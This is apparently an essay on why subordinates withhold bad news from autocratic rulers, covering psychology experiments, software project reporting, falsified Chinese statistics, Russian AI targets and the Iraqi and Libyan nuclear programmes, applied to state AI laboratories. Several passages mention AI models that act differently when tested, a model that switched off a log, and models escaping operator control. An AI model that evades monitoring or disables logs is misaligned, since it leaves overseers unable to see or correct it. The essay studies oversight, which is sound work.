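*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) showed in eleven experiments that people dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger plainly did not cause it. Warren (2019) describes several of the experiments in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read it out. Participants who lost liked the colleague less than winners did. In another, participants imagined a hospital visit and disliked the nurse who told them that a biopsy showed cancer, but not a second nurse who was there to book the next appointment. Participants who lost a 50-cent bet on whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words thought that the researcher who told them had hoped they would lose. In one experiment, people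 also judged the bearer of bad news less competent.

People disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. A scientist who admits to trouble after years of cheerful reports can therefore expect a worse reception than one who reported problems from the start. This gives an adviser who has begun to mislead the ruler another reason to continue. John and colleagues also found that people disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well. A ruler might therefore forgive an old friend or former bodyguard for a warning that would ruin a scientist.

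Superiors can punish candour without dismissing anyone. NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) summarises a field study and a scenario experiment in which leaders saw subordinates who challenged them as more threatening and gave them less power. They assumed that supportive subordinates shared their goals and gave them more power. Leaders penalised challenges less and rewarded support more when the subordinate had helped them personally.

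A warning can also fail because the person giving it has a low rank. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes a 1950s experiment with US Navy bomber crews in which one member knew the correct answer to a problem. When that member was the pilot, 94 percent of the group accepted the answer, compared with 80 percent for the navigator and 63 percent for the gunner. In a state AI laboratory, the person who ran the tests and knows most about the model's faults may also be junior.

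The threat of punishment does not always silence people. In November 2022, researchers put 1,512 people into pairs for an online game. One player could press a button to earn £1, but doing so might take money from a fund for the Red Cross. The other player, the informant, knew how much the fund would lose and could pay 10 pence to tell the first player. When punishment was impossible, 40 percent of informants were willing to pay to report a loss of 50 pence, 58 percent a loss of £1 and 72 percent a loss of £2.50. In another version, the first player could say beforehand whether he wanted to know, and could afterwards take away part of the informant's pay. Neither the request nor the threat measurably changed how much informants revealed.

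The informants did not expect to be punished more for telling than for keeping quiet, and they were right. Players who had asked for the information punished 32 percent of those who withheld it, while players who had asked not to know punished 15 percent of those who told them anyway. This fits the early-warning model, in which people stay silent only if speaking up harms them more than silence does. The players were anonymous equals who would never meet again, so the game is weak evidence about a ruler who remembers for years who embarrassed him.

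### Failing software projects

Software projects are the closest match to AI work that researchers have studied in detail. Outsiders cannot see how much of a program works, and even insiders need expertise and subjective judgement to say how far along it is. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites CONFIRM, a failed $125 million reservation system for Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent-a-Car. Senior managers claimed to be surprised by the project's true state and blamed employees for not telling them in time.

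In a typical experiment, subjects read about a troubled project, imagine that they belong to the team and rate how likely they would be to report the trouble. Most of these studies assume that a person first decides that someone ought to report the problem, then that it is his own responsibility, and only then whether he is willing to do it.

*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much harm would follow if nobody reported the bad news and how much wrongdoing the subject had seen on the project. According to *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007), the earlier paper's model explained 24 percent of the variation in people's willingness to report.

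Some of their findings did not hold up when Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*. As in the original, people who thought that someone should report the news felt more responsible for doing so, at least inside the organisation. But those who felt more responsible were now more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the opposite of the original result. Seeing a project as riskier also did not reliably persuade people that they ought to report it. Because results differed this much between nearly identical experiments, no single role-playing study can settle how people would treat a warning about AI.

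Park tested the effect of the severity of harm more directly, with 155 American students. They read that their company had promised to deliver a program within a week and that the program had a serious bug. In one version, the program controlled radiation treatment and the bug would give patients a lethal dose. In the other, it managed clients' savings and the bug would bankrupt them. The table gives the students' average willingness to report on a seven-point scale.

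| Effect of the bug | Harms 99 percent of users | Harms one user in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal radiation dose | 6.26 | 5.14 |
| Bankruptcy | 5.89 | 4.71 |

More widespread harm raised willingness by about 1.1 points, or 0.8 of a standard deviation. That is a small increase for such a large difference in danger, and the students did not rate death as significantly more serious than bankruptcy. Still, all four averages were above the midpoint of the scale, although the students knew they would face no personal liability and would have had no reason to report if they cared only about avoiding blame. Students who described themselves as more moral were more willing to report, so conscience seems to have some influence, at least when reporting carries no penalty.

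The victims in Park's scenarios were third parties. Bad news may be harder to deliver when it matters a great deal to the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes how researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. A dangerous flaw in a ruler's favourite model threatens third parties and is also very bad news for the ruler.

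In a second experiment, Park found that students were more willing to report a problem that seemed more urgent. Urgency would encourage an engineer to report a problem with a system about to go into service, but not a concern that a more capable model might escape control at some unknown date.

Role-plays measure what people say they would do. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) used a simulation model and a survey of 56 project managers to estimate how often managers actually bias their reports. According to a summary by Keil and colleagues, managers bias 60 percent of status reports on high-risk projects and are twice as likely to make things look better as to make them look worse. That means about 40 percent of reports have an optimistic bias and 20 percent a pessimistic one. These figures are rough because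 they depend on the model and on managers' own accounts. The pessimistic reports may partly reflect the ratchet effect.

Bias can also build up as a report passes through several people. If a researcher, a laboratory head and a ministry official each independently added an optimistic bias to 40 percent of reports, about 78 percent of reports would reach the ruler with at least one such bias. The true figure could be lower if officials corrected for their subordinates' exaggerations, or higher if they all wanted to please the same ruler.

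### Rewards, detection and blame

In *Reporting bad news about software projects*, Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003) ran matching experiments in the United States and Singapore. They varied whether a person could expect reward or punishment for reporting bad news (the organisational climate) and whether the person could keep the news hidden over time. Both factors affected willingness to report, but the Americans responded more to the climate and the Singaporeans more to whether they could hide the news. Keil and others examined the same two factors in a 2004 experiment, and Park notes that their model explained 38 percent of the variation in willingness to report.

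A ruler could in principle change both conditions by protecting those who bring bad news and ordering tests that make it hard to hide. If his subordinates behaved like the Singaporeans, the tests would help more than a promise of leniency.

In 2007 Keil, Im and Mähring studied the wish to save face. They gave some subjects in the United States and South Korea a chance to shift the blame for a failing software project onto someone else. Without that chance, they detected no difference between the Americans and the Koreans. Having it significantly affected the Americans' willingness to report the trouble, but the researchers found no significant effect among the Koreans. This contrast does not establish that the effect differs between the countries, since the Korean effect may have been too small to detect.

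If a scapegoat does make bad news easier to report, rulers should hear sooner about failures that their officials can blame on outsiders. Foreign controls on chip exports would give an AI laboratory an excuse for slow progress. The laboratory would find it much harder to blame outsiders for a home-built model that evades its operators.

These comparisons concern national culture rather than regime type. Keil, Im and Mähring compared two democracies, since South Korea was already one when they published their results. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, but Singapore also differs from the United States in law, schooling and size, and two countries are too few to separate these influences. The experiments cannot show whether an official would act differently under a personalist ruler than under a ruling party.

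### When superiors check

Audits can lead teams to disclose less, even if people report more honestly when they cannot hide bad news. Keil and colleagues studied nine government software projects in one American state, where an independent board could cut off a project's funding. They interviewed 95 people, from programmers to board members. On some projects, the team thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, so it became defensive in its reports. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and looked harder, and the team then disclosed even less.

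The researchers had no similar unaudited projects for comparison, so the interviews show how an audit can backfire but not how often. They also don't contradict Tan and colleagues, whose subjects considered whether they could hide bad news at all, because the auditors in the American state still relied heavily on what the teams chose to tell them. An AI audit that consists of questioning the laboratory has the same weakness, but the laboratory can hide less if outsiders run their own tests on the model.

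The surveys that Keil and colleagues review suggest that the wider organisation matters too. Project members reported misleading their superiors less often where they thought people followed the rules strictly, and more often where they thought self-interest dominated. More ambitious members were also more likely to misreport. A separate survey of 561 project managers found that selective reporting depended partly on how powerful the executive was and how much the manager trusted him. These are associations among company and government staff, and dishonest people may simply be more inclined to describe their workplace as selfish. If the associations also hold in a personalist autocracy, they suggest more misreporting there, because the ruler can change the rules at will and ambitious officials depend on his favour.

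## Falsified official figures in autocracies

Officials in an autocracy who tell the truth can lose a promotion or even their lives, a much greater risk than people in an experiment face. Stalin's government executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 Soviet census because it disliked their findings. Economists and political scientists can check some official figures against a second measure of the same thing that officials cannot alter, looking for gaps between the two where officials have a reason to lie. Their studies cover economic growth, corruption, accidents and air pollution, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

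### Growth figures and light at night

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* (Martinez, 2022) compares the GDP growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light recorded by satellites. Countries generally give off more light as they get richer, and governments cannot alter the satellite images. The study uses data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and Freedom House's yearly index of political freedom, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title.

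Suppose that night-time light grows by 10 percent in both a democracy and an autocracy, but the democracy reports 3 percent growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and the autocracy reports 4 percent. This difference alone wouldn't prove that the autocracy overstates its growth, because it might have more mines or fewer street lamps. Martinez found that autocracies still reported more growth for the same increase in light after he allowed for differences in economic structure and level of development. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. Over 20 years, this would turn actual growth of 49 percent into reported growth of 70 percent.

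The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. Martinez also broke GDP into its parts and found, as he explained in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside can check, but not trade figures, which third parties can verify. A difference in lighting habits would not explain this pattern.

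Critics doubt that light tracks growth closely enough for such comparisons. In *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) studied counties in China and the United States and districts in Indonesia. They found that how much GDP growth accompanies a given increase in light depends on the size of the area, whether it is urban, the period and the satellite. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP grows. When researchers shone banks of 1,000-watt lamps skyward from dark wilderness, a satellite detected them on only half the nights. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson list blurring, a cap on recorded brightness and a lack of calibration as further flaws of the older satellites, which supplied Martinez's data.

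Gibson, Kim and Li criticised other studies, which apply the ratio of GDP to light in one place to another. A crude measure would create a false gap between regimes only if its errors were different in autocracies. That could happen if, for example, autocracies built new suburbs at a different pace, so the figure of 35 percent is less certain than the conclusion that autocracies overstate growth.

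The result is also an average, and individual countries may differ. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night-time light to decide how much weight to give other indicators of the Chinese economy. They recall that Li Keqiang, later China's premier, was running a province when he told an American diplomat that its official statistics were "man-made" and that he watched electricity production, rail freight and bank loans instead. Clark and his co-authors found that bank loans deserved more than half the weight in such an index and freight much less than a third. For late 2015, when many investors feared a collapse, their index put growth slightly above the official rate.

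This contradicts Martinez less directly than it seems to. Clark and his co-authors converted their index into growth rates by fitting it to the official GDP figures for 2004–2012. If China had overstated its growth by the same amount every year in that period, their forecast would have included the overstatement. They also note that the GDP figures reported by the provinces add up to about 5.6 percent more than the national figure on average. Observers believe that provincial governors exaggerate and that the central government corrects for it.

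A ruler may know that the published figures are false, and may have ordered officials to inflate them to impress citizens or lenders. To find out whether subordinates mislead their superiors, researchers therefore need to see the reports that the superiors received.

### Complaints that officials did not pass on

*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) analyses emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, a level of government between the province and the county. The department had to follow citizens' complaints on the internet and report them to the province. It sent the province some of its monitoring reports and kept others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could see both what officials knew and what they left out.

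Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them to the province. The table shows what happened to complaints that accused officials of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or violence.

| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties where prefecture leaders had been born or had worked | 187 | 71 | 38% |
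| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

Officials passed on to their superiors 43 percent of the complaints that did not accuse the prefecture itself, and about half that share of the complaints that did. The gap was still 21 percentage points after Pan and Chen controlled for other explanations, such as the issue's importance and whether the province was responsible for it. The evidence that officials also protected counties with ties to their leaders is weaker, because the result in the main analysis is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold.

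The department did not always treat similar accusations the same way. It reported a post that accused a county police chief of torturing suspects into confessing, but did not pass on a post that accused about ten city-management officers in a different county of beating citizens for amusement outside a conference on social stability.

Officials were also 46 points more likely to withhold complaints about problems that affected a group than about those that affected one person or household. In Park's role-playing experiment, more widespread harm made students more willing to report a software bug. The Chinese officials did the opposite, perhaps because a grievance that many people share reflects worse on the local government. Officials were 51 points more likely to pass on complaints to their superiors if the language was the most positive rather than the most negative. Only 20 of the monitoring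 reports described public feeling as negative overall, and they always softened it with a phrase such as "neutral to negative".

The prefecture Pan and Chen studied rarely needed to invent anything. It deleted accusations from its own websites, but most were on sites it did not control and stayed public. Provincial officials could have read them but relied mainly on reports from the level below. Pan and Chen argue that omission is safer than falsification because a department that reports regularly has technically followed its instructions. A laboratory head who reports an accurate test score without mentioning that a log was disabled has the same protection.

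The department's position explains much of this. Its head depended on prefecture leaders for promotion, not on the provincial propaganda department. An office that monitors a state AI laboratory would be in a similar position if the laboratory's patron controlled the office's staff.

The leak covers one prefecture, and Pan and Chen could not see phone calls or meetings. They argue that the omissions in the emails still suggest that the province did not have the full picture, because hiding complaints would have been riskier if it had other good sources. The prefecture does not look unusual, since 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures had the same combination of ambitious local leaders and provincial superiors who already held high party rank. Pan and Chen could not establish whether the accusations were true, so they measured how often officials hid allegations, which may differ from how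 often they hid crimes.

### Deaths under the ceiling

When there is no second measure, researchers can look for suspicious patterns in the figures themselves. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) examined a programme China started in 2004 to reduce accidental deaths. Each province received "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, and exceeding one could hold back its officials' promotions.

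Fisman and Wang found that the number of reported death totals dropped sharply just above the ceiling. Honest reporting should produce about as many totals just above the ceiling as just below it, because officials can't control the number of accidental deaths that precisely. The drop suggests that officials lowered totals that were slightly over the ceiling, but it doesn't show which provinces did so or how many deaths they hid.

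The programme may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives, but those incentives could also have encouraged them to hide deaths. Fewer deaths in one year led to a lower ceiling in the next, so officials had a reason to report extra deaths to keep the ceiling high. Fisman and Wang looked for this ratchet effect and found no sign of it. Laboratories may likewise be less inclined to understate their progress than the theory suggests, at least where a good result this year matters more to them than an easier target next year.

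Misreporting can also affect who gets promoted. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016) compared two measures of how well Chinese mayors had enforced the one-child policy. The mayors' self-reported results predicted promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. The researchers explain this with a model in which the government wants to promote able people but underestimates how hard their results are to verify. If a ruler chose laboratory heads in the same way, he would gradually fill the posts with people good at reporting success.

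### Automatic pollution monitors

Chinese city officials used to report air pollution themselves, but the government eventually replaced their reports with readings from a network of automatic monitors, which the environment ministry announced in 2012. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, used news reports to find the date when automatic monitoring began in each of 123 cities with 654 stations, according to the American Economic Association, and compared pollution readings from before and after.

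Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 percent on the day that a machine took over, and stayed higher. The air had no reason to become dirtier that day, so the jump must have come from the way people measured or reported it. A station that would have reported 100 micrograms under the old system now reported 135, so the old figure had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

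Greenstone and colleagues found in the working-paper version that underreporting had been worse in poorer and more polluted cities. If the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones, that would not easily explain this difference. The false figures also left citizens unable to protect themselves against pollution they did not know about. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

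The monitors worked because they sent their readings directly to the central government and the public, in real time. *E vs G*, a study of Chinese environmental policy, points out that continuous monitoring stopped local authorities from reporting only the cleaner days or hours. The central government could also find odd results by comparing stations. It had declared a "war on pollution" and wanted accurate figures, even though they made the country look worse.

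Officials could still cheat. In 2015 the environment ministry announced a two-year investigation into faked air-quality data, according to Dialogue Earth's *China promises crackdown on fake air quality data* (2015). Some local governments focused on cleaning the air around the monitors, and pollution near them fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. China also contracted the stations out to six firms, which were supposed to keep local officials from interfering. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* compares the stations' readings with satellite measurements to test whether this worked.

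Even so, Axbard and Deng found that better information from the monitors led officials to enforce pollution rules against local firms more often, and that total pollution fell. The effects were stronger where officials had little room to manipulate the data.

### What could serve as a monitor for AI

The nearest equivalent for AI progress is a secret test run by outsiders. Secrecy keeps the questions out of the model's training data, and having outsiders run the test stops the laboratory from discarding bad runs. The testers must also be sure that they have the model people will use. Otherwise the laboratory could submit an expensive version and install a cheaper one in the ministries, much as local governments cleaned the air around the monitors.

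Electricity use could help check AI laboratories' claims, as night-time light helps check official economic figures. If a laboratory says it has trained a very large model, an inspector can check whether its data centre drew enough power to train it. This would expose an invented training run, but it would not show how good the model is.

Automatic records could help officials detect danger. In the invented case, the model switched off a log. If a computer outside the laboratory's control had kept a copy of that log, officials in the capital would have seen the gap without waiting for the laboratory head to tell them, though they would still have had to decide what it meant.

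Air pollution is also easier to monitor because it has standard units and loss of control over AI does not. Measuring the air doesn't change it, whereas some AI models behave differently when a task looks like a test. A ruler could therefore get reliable figures on a model's skills or number of users long before he could get one for its danger.

### Research under targets

Outsiders can check the papers that state AI laboratories publish, but universities set targets for papers too. For *Research misconduct in China*, Zhang and Wang (2024) interviewed academics at three elite Chinese universities about the effects of a national plan to build world-class institutions. In their account, the state asked for world-class research, universities turned this into demanding targets, and departments raised the requirements further for individual researchers. Some of those researchers felt they could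 not keep their jobs without breaking the rules.

Interviews at three universities can help explain how targets lead to misconduct, but not how common it is. Retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper, may give a count of cases. In December 2023, Van Noorden reported in *Nature* that journals had retracted a record number of papers that year, more than 10,000. Among countries that publish many papers, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Russia and China had the highest retraction rates over the previous two decades, each above 20 per 10,000 papers.

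A country's retraction rate depends partly on where its researchers publish and how hard anyone looks for fraud. More than 8,000 of the 2023 retractions came from a single publisher, Hindawi, which was clearing out papers that had passed through corrupted peer review. Journals also retract papers for honest mistakes. Besides their politics, the four countries differ from most democracies in that many of their institutions have rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish. The retraction data fit the idea that targets encourage misconduct, but they cannot separate the effect of targets from that of autocracy.

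### Russia's AI adoption targets

Russia now has AI targets with many of the same features. According to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS leader participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in June 2026 that Russia had nearly 200 targets for AI use in 2026. They cover 13 sectors and apply to 20 federal bodies.

A federal information system shows progress towards the targets in real time. Unlike the pollution network, it relies on data that the agencies enter themselves. The Analytical Center and a second centre then verify the entries, but both belong to the government that set the targets. Their checks are a real safeguard if staff can inspect the systems in use, but a weak one if they only confirm that an agency has sent the right documents.

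No published evidence shows that Russian agencies have falsified these figures. The prediction that they will is based on the Chinese studies and Martinez's comparison of regimes. It could be wrong if, for example, the targets are easy enough to meet honestly or the verifiers are strict.

Researchers could test the prediction if Russia published the results for each target. Suppose that 40 results fell within two points of their targets. If agencies had no control over the exact figure, about 20 should be above target and 20 below. The probability of 35 or more landing above by chance would be less than one in a million. Such a result would not by itself prove fraud, because officials have much more control over chatbot installations than over accidental deaths, and an agency that is slightly short in December can install a few more chatbots and meet its target honestly.

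Server records would provide a better check. If a ministry reported that 80 percent of its staff used an AI assistant and the records showed that 30 percent had opened it in the past month, officials would have to explain the difference. By analogy with Martinez's findings, exaggeration should be greatest for results that no outsider can check, such as hours saved, and smallest for purchases that also appear in a supplier's accounts. The Chinese complaints suggest that agencies would also omit failures. An agency could report every installation accurately and not mention that a system gave citizens wrong answers, unless a target required it to count those errors.

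## What weapons scientists told Saddam, Gaddafi and Perón about progress

Scientists who build nuclear weapons for a dictator have to convince the dictator himself, or a relative he has put in charge. Their position is therefore closer to that of the head of a state AI laboratory than is that of an agency that inflates its chatbot figures to convince a ministry. Weapons scientists work in secret on something the ruler badly wants and cannot judge, and success may be years away. Historians have read some of their reports and interviewed people who took part, which nobody can yet do for AI. But such records survive from only a few countries, and the witnesses often had reasons to distort their accounts.

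### Iraq before the Gulf War

The hardest part of making a uranium bomb is enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 percent in natural uranium to the very high share a bomb needs. Iraq first relied on electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more tightly. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar led the work. According to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), Saddam Hussein had detained Jafar for objecting to the jailing of another leading nuclear scientist, and put him back in charge after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (Duelfer, 2004) adds that Saddam released him only when he agreed to work on the weapon.

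In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) points out in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that they did not specify what they would have achieved by then. The vague wording gave them some protection, because Saddam could not easily say later which part of the promise they had broken.

By April 1987, Iraq's nuclear scientists knew that they would miss their deadline. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) describes a meeting of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission that month at which Jafar, who seemed nervous, presented a far more detailed progress report than usual. Pilot trials of the electromagnetic method were still not giving reliable results. The programme had spent so much on that method that the alternatives had made little progress either. The first commissioner to comment asked whether Saddam would hear about this, and the answer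 was no. The discussion went on for hours, and senior participants later remembered it as the most stressful meeting of the programme.

Jafar reported the failure honestly to the commissioners, one level below Saddam, but they did not tell Saddam. They were Jafar's senior colleagues and expected Saddam to hold them all responsible, so they had as much reason as Jafar to hide the failure. The early-warning model predicts this silence when people expect a ruler to punish an admission as harshly as a failure.

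They had reason to expect this. In 1982, Saddam asked for creative ideas on how to end his war with Iran, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion. Saddam's health minister suggested that he resign temporarily and return once there was peace, and Saddam had the minister executed.

The scientists soon could no longer deny the delays, so they blamed another agency. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a strategic blunder, because the agency's head was Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by giving him the nuclear programme. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013) dates the takeover to May 1987, a month after the commission's meeting. As in the experiment in which Americans could shift the blame for a failing software project, having someone else to blame affected what people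 were willing to report, but Saddam still did not get a technical account of what had gone wrong.

Kamil turned to gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms gather near the wall. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Hymans writes that Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid of displeasing Kamil. Kamil then gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

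In theory, people should promise less when they expect to still be in their posts on the due date. Obeidi did the opposite, presumably because he feared Kamil's immediate anger more than a missed deadline a year later. He had already halved his estimate, and the deadline Kamil gave him was about a sixteenth of the time he thought he needed. Kamil may have thought he was cutting a padded estimate, as sceptical superiors often do. An engineer who had been through this once would have good reason to say four years the next time.

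Obeidi's team recovered from the cracked rotor and got a centrifuge working. According to the publisher's description of his memoir, on the Givens Books website, the team achieved something close to a technical impossibility in a matter of months. But Hibbs quotes Hymans's finding that the centrifuge effort had accumulated no enriched uranium by the end of the war in 1991.

By 1990 the original deadline had arrived. Imad Khadduri, who coordinated the programme's scientific and engineering information, found that year's report to Saddam in 1991 while copying Jafar's top-secret documents to an optical disc. He told the Associated Press, in *Ex-bombmakers say they lied to Saddam*, that the report's clever wording could easily have convinced a reader that Iraq had produced a couple of kilograms of enriched uranium instead of a couple of grams. A bomb would have needed about 18 kilograms, so two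 kilograms would have been 11 percent of the required amount, while two grams was about a hundredth of 1 percent.

If Khadduri describes the report accurately, its wording was selective but not false. Kamil went further. Two weeks after Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamil launched a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that Iraq had bought legally in the late 1970s. That autumn, according to Braut-Hegghammer, he told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of acquiring nuclear weapons, which was untrue. As a member of Saddam's family, he could perhaps risk a lie that a physicist would have avoided.

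The effect of these reports is hard to judge. Kamil made his claim after the invasion, so it cannot have influenced Saddam's decision to invade, which Good Authority attributes mainly to Iraq's economic troubles. But Saddam invaded at a particularly sensitive moment for the nuclear programme, without a realistic idea of how long a bomb would take. Senior Iraqis later told investigators that the outcome would have been very different if he had waited until he had a bomb.

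### Wonder weapons after 1991

UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme after the Gulf War, but Iraqi scientists kept proposing weapons. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, said that around 1997 and 1998 the scientists realised they could take fanciful plans directly to Saddam and get his approval and large sums of money. *Accounting for the Lack of Iraqi WMD* (Pipes, 2004) quotes a press account of Kay's remarks.

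The Survey Group found that Saddam admired science and liked his subordinates to contact him privately, because it helped him keep a check on their superiors. In January 2000 a retired defence scientist used this kind of access to win his support for a drone, over the objections of Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry. The project never got beyond two prototypes, and Huwaysh called it an expensive failure. *Regime Strategic Intent* mentions several references to such "pet projects", none of which involved nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their proponents had often exaggerated their technical merits.

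In the drone's case, a direct line to the ruler helped a scientist get around the one official who had tried to stop a bad project. Such a line should also help an honest researcher whose director is hiding a problem. But the ruler still has to judge what he hears, and a scientist with an exciting proposal has more reason to use the line than one with a warning.

American military researchers reached a similar conclusion from a two-year study called the Iraqi Perspectives Project. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* quotes the study's finding that scientists always said the next wonder weapon was just around the corner. An air defence officer told the researchers that officers lied to one another, from first lieutenant up, until the lie reached Saddam.

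Saddam knew that his subordinates tended to lie. During the war with Iran he visited army units and asked pointed questions, but by 1998 he had become reclusive and did so less often. He could learn from such visits whether a brigade had working tanks, but he would not have learned whether a separator was producing grams or kilograms.

Saddam did occasionally hear bad news. Huwaysh told interrogators that at a meeting in late 2002, Saddam's son Qusay boasted that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991. Huwaysh replied that it was 100 times weaker, because the people were not ready to fight. Qusay was angry, but Saddam said nothing. Huwaysh's account makes him look good, though it fits his documented opposition to the drone.

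Kay thought that the scientists had fooled Saddam as well as American intelligence. FAIR, a media watchdog, objected that Kay had never published evidence for this, and that reports of scientists exaggerating paper research to get money did not show that Iraq's leaders believed in weapons that did not exist. The Survey Group's interviews mostly support FAIR. In late 2002 Saddam told his Revolutionary Command Council that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, which many members had not known. After his capture, he said he had kept the matter ambiguous to deter Iran. The Iraqi Perspectives Project found that even Saddam had some lingering doubt, but the evidence better supports the conclusion that scientists misled him about the value of their projects, not about whether he had an arsenal.

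Foreign governments made a larger mistake. According to the Arms Control Association's *Kay Revives Fracas Over U.S. Intelligence on Iraq*, Kay told the US Senate that analysts had overestimated Iraq's ability to produce weapons because they had not understood the scale of Iraqi corruption. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraqi WMD (or lack thereof)* (2004) called this an excuse, since UN inspectors had already published ample evidence of crippling management problems. Inflated reports were at most one cause of the error, because analysts had also lost their main source of information when the inspectors left in 1998, and Iraq had a long record of deceiving those inspectors. Inflated reports would be more dangerous if a foreign intelligence service intercepted an AI laboratory's briefings to its ruler, because the service would be reading the exaggerated claims and might speed up its own country's programme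 in response.

### How close Iraq came

Many of these accounts come from Iraqis who spoke after 2003, when it was safer to say they had worked on a hopeless project than on one that nearly succeeded. Khadduri had left Iraq and wrote his book to refute American claims about Iraq's weapons. Two other physicists who told the Associated Press that the bomb had never been realistic, Abdel Mehdi Talib and Hamed al-Bahili, had not worked on the programme. The Survey Group noted that many detainees feared prosecution and blamed people who could not contradict them, including the dead. Kamil had been dead since 1996, so stories of his bullying, including Obeidi's story of the 45 days, call for some caution.

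The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors dismantled the programme, saw no sign that Iraq had ever produced more than a few grams of highly enriched uranium. This physical evidence supports Khadduri's account of how little Iraq produced, but not his claim that the report to Saddam implied kilograms.

Hymans argues that the programme was collapsing from within before the war. Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium, and Kamil's methods had left its scientists exhausted, cynical and divided. Hymans concedes they had enough equipment to build a bomb within a couple of years, but thinks a team in this state could not have done it. Braut-Hegghammer believes Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. In her account, the reorganisation after 1987 was beginning to work, and Kamil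 had bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, breaking Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help.

The tiny output up to 1991 does not settle this, because enrichment programmes can produce almost nothing for years and then much more once their machines work. Even Khadduri, who wanted to play down the threat, wrote that Iraq would have needed at least several more years, which is compatible with a bomb in the mid-1990s. Braut-Hegghammer's estimate seems at least as plausible as Hymans's. If she is right, a programme that exaggerates its present results can still be dangerous, because it may be only a few years from success.

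### Libya

Libya spent three decades on a nuclear programme and never came close to building a weapon. According to Braut-Hegghammer, scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without results. Staff left some equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it, and sand clogged the cooling pipes of a Soviet research reactor. Employees often stayed at home because of the commute or worked second jobs for extra money. The regime could not simply dismiss them, partly because Libya had so few scientists.

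Muammar Gaddafi knew no nuclear science and heard only selected information. Like Saddam, he came to suspect this and imposed extra controls, with mixed results. Libya later bought everything the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had to sell, but could not put the parts together. Hymans reports that when inspectors arrived after Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, they found much of the merchandise in its original crates. A list of purchases would still have made the programme look impressive, much as a count of AI chips can make a laboratory look more capable than it is.

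Braut-Hegghammer traces the failures in Iraq and Libya to the way personalist rulers protect themselves. They weaken ministries, party bodies and other institutions that might rival them, and then have nobody competent to plan or audit a complicated project. Saddam did this by creating competing agencies that blamed one another. Gaddafi did even more damage by dismantling most of the state in the 1970s. On this theory, scientists can report selectively without being caught because the ruler has destroyed his means of checking what they say, whether or not he is unusually cruel.

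### Argentina's fusion reactor

Juan Perón's Argentina fits the definition of a personalist autocracy less neatly, since he won the 1946 presidential election. But he ruled with growing repression and personally sponsored a scientist whose work nobody around him could assess. According to Hibbs, Perón wanted a bomb, had alienated his country's own scientists, and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian who persuaded Perón that he had valuable nuclear secrets.

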